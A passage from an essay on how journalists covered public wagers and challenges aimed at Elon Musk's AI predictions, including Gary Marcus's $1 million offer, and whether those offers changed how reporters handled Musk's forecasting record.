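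Tangermann did hold Musk to the AI date that month, putting it first in a list of failed predictions. But his story was about traders, found by NBC News, who profit from betting against Musk on Polymarket and Kalshi. A journalist could report Bensoussan's $36,000 as a result because it came from bets that other people had lost, but nobody had won or lost anything on Marcus's $1 million offer.

A public challenge can still lead to a useful report if the other side replies, because reporters then have something to check. Musk answered Acemoglu's suggestion that he pledge his fortune to charity with a vague promise, and Globes' *רובוטים וכלכלת העתיד* compared it with his past giving. The Israeli newspaper noted that his foundation held about $14 billion at the end of 2025, and that about three-quarters of his donations in 2024, some $370 million, had gone to a Texas non-profit headed by one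 of his senior aides. Musk did not reply to Marcus, so reporters had only one sentence to write about it, and that was old news by the time of the next forecast.

Whether the offers influenced coverage can only be inferred from examples like these. VentureBeat might have called Marcus in 2022 even without an offer, since he was already well known for arguing about AGI on Twitter. Musk's record had also drawn interest before the offers. In March 2022, Fortune (2022) reviewed his past predictions, including a 2014 warning that something dangerous would happen with AI within five to ten years. Clearer Thinking, a website about better reasoning, later collected his predictions by searching his posts for words such as "predict" and "forecast".

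The April 2024 articles come closest to allowing a comparison of coverage with and without an offer, because Marcus made his a day after the news of Musk's forecast. Slashdot and Morris, who wrote before the offer or within hours of it, compared the forecast with Musk's earlier dates. Of the three articles that mentioned the offer, only Gizmodo's clearly covered Musk's record, in a list. With so few articles, this could easily be chance, but a reporter who already has a critic and a large sum of money to write about may feel less need to look up old forecasts.
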